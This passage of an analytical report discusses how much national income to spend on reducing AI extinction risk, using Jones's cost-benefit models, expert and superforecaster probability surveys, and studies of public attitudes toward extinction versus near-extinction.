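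Jones also points out that poor people gain more from growth than rich people do, so they might accept a larger risk. A single threshold hides that disagreement, and it doesn't give a company the right to take the risk on everyone's behalf.

### What share of national income should go to prevention?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI development will go ahead and asks how much to spend on making it safer. Jones uses the Covid-19 pandemic as a benchmark, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output to limit a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

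In the main example, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending one year's national output would remove a quarter of it. Each life is valued at $10 million, and later generations count for nothing. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of national output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

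| Change to the main example | Best share of output to spend each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The original risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The original risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One later generation, as large as the present one, also counts | 29.5% |

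Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, in which the risk before any spending ranged from 0 to 2 percent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of output and was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the simulations. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. In the main example, spending nothing is best if the risk starts at 0.1 percent.

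Shulman and Thornley recommend spending money on smaller reductions in risk than Jones would pay for because they are far more optimistic about how much the money can reduce it. In Jones's main example, $400 billion would lower the risk by only about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect a reduction 20 times as large from their measures, although these also cover pandemics and nuclear war. Both figures are guesses. Jones's method also doesn't show how anyone could usefully spend 15.8 percent of American output, more than $4 trillion a year, on AI safety. The first few billion dollars, spent on the most promising research, might achieve much more than Jones's formula implies.

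### How likely do experts think extinction is?

People who give a probability of disaster from AI are often answering different questions. The best-known figure comes from a 2023 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers about extinction in several ways. In one version, which set no time limit, 1,321 researchers gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent. People could survive disempowerment, so neither figure measures only the risk of death. Shulman and Thornley note that in an earlier survey, small differences in wording changed researchers' answers implausibly.

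*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered a similar question. Their mean estimate before the event was 50.5 percent. People who choose to attend a talk about a danger are likely to be worried about it already, so this figure is weak evidence of what experts or the public think.

The newest large panel of forecasts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In May and June 2026, the institute asked AI experts about an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of people die within five years, a much broader category than extinction. The experts answered separately for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

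| Catastrophe happens by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Some researchers at AI companies have given higher figures for extinction itself. A senior researcher at Anthropic put the chance above 10 percent, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a figure of at least 10 percent and called it "ridiculously high". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". These researchers know the technology well, but they chose to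 speak out, so their views may not be typical of their colleagues'.

Other forecasters think the danger is very small. A post by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describes a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. The median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events. Seven participants put the risk at exactly zero. Among the rest, the middle 90 percent of estimates ran from about one in a million to 37 percent.

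Discussion does not seem to close such gaps easily. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 people who disagreed about the danger worked together on the question. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. Some forecasters in the 2026 survey gave as a reason for doubt that smaller disasters might prompt governments to act before 10 percent of humanity could die. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5 percent of experts predicted that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. They could consistently hold that view and still fear a catastrophe, as Jones's models show.

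Even the sceptics' 0.12 percent risk would amount to about 400,000 expected American deaths if the catastrophe killed everyone, and removing a tenth of that risk would be worth about $400 billion. Removing that tenth would cost about $50 billion at the rate Shulman and Thornley assume for their measures, but about $9 trillion on Jones's main assumptions. A person who puts the risk at one in a million can dismiss nearly all such spending, since removing a tenth of that risk would be worth only $330 million to Americans. Someone can therefore justify ignoring the danger only if they are extremely confident that it is tiny or have good reason to think that nothing affordable would reduce it.

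### Does extinction seem worse than near-extinction?

If only people alive today count, extinction is bad in proportion to the number of people it kills, so losing the last fifth of humanity is no worse than losing the first fifth. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether the public agrees. They adapted Parfit's comparison and asked British and American participants about three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked extinction as the worst. But when asked which difference was greater, fewer than one in four chose the difference between losing 80 percent and losing everyone over the difference between no catastrophe and losing 80 percent.

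Someone who counts only people alive today should agree with the majority of participants. In a population of eight billion, the smaller catastrophe kills 6.4 billion people and extinction kills another 1.6 billion, so the difference between no catastrophe and the smaller one is four times as large as the difference between the smaller one and extinction. Participants saw all the outcomes together, and most gave the answer that follows from counting deaths, so their answers don't show scope insensitivity.

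In other versions of the question, where the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them or threatened zebras instead of humans, close to half of the participants thought that losing the last fifth made the greater difference. About three quarters thought so when told that survivors would have a very long future, far better than the present. Many people therefore seem to care about later generations, but they focus mostly on the billions of deaths unless something directs their attention to the future.

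In *How important is the end of humanity?*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2023) asked people in the United States and China how much priority to give to preventing extinction. People wanted society to spend far more on prevention but saw it as one of several important problems. The median American put the risk of extinction this century at 5 percent and thought it would have to be about 30 percent for prevention to become the highest priority.

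A 30 percent risk of eight billion deaths over a century amounts to an expected 24 million deaths a year, somewhat more than heart and circulatory diseases now cause. At 5 percent, the expected toll is four million a year. Someone who ranks problems by how many living people they kill could therefore defend a threshold of about 30 percent. But a government also needs to know how many deaths each additional dollar would prevent, because a smaller problem can deserve the money first if it is cheaper to reduce.
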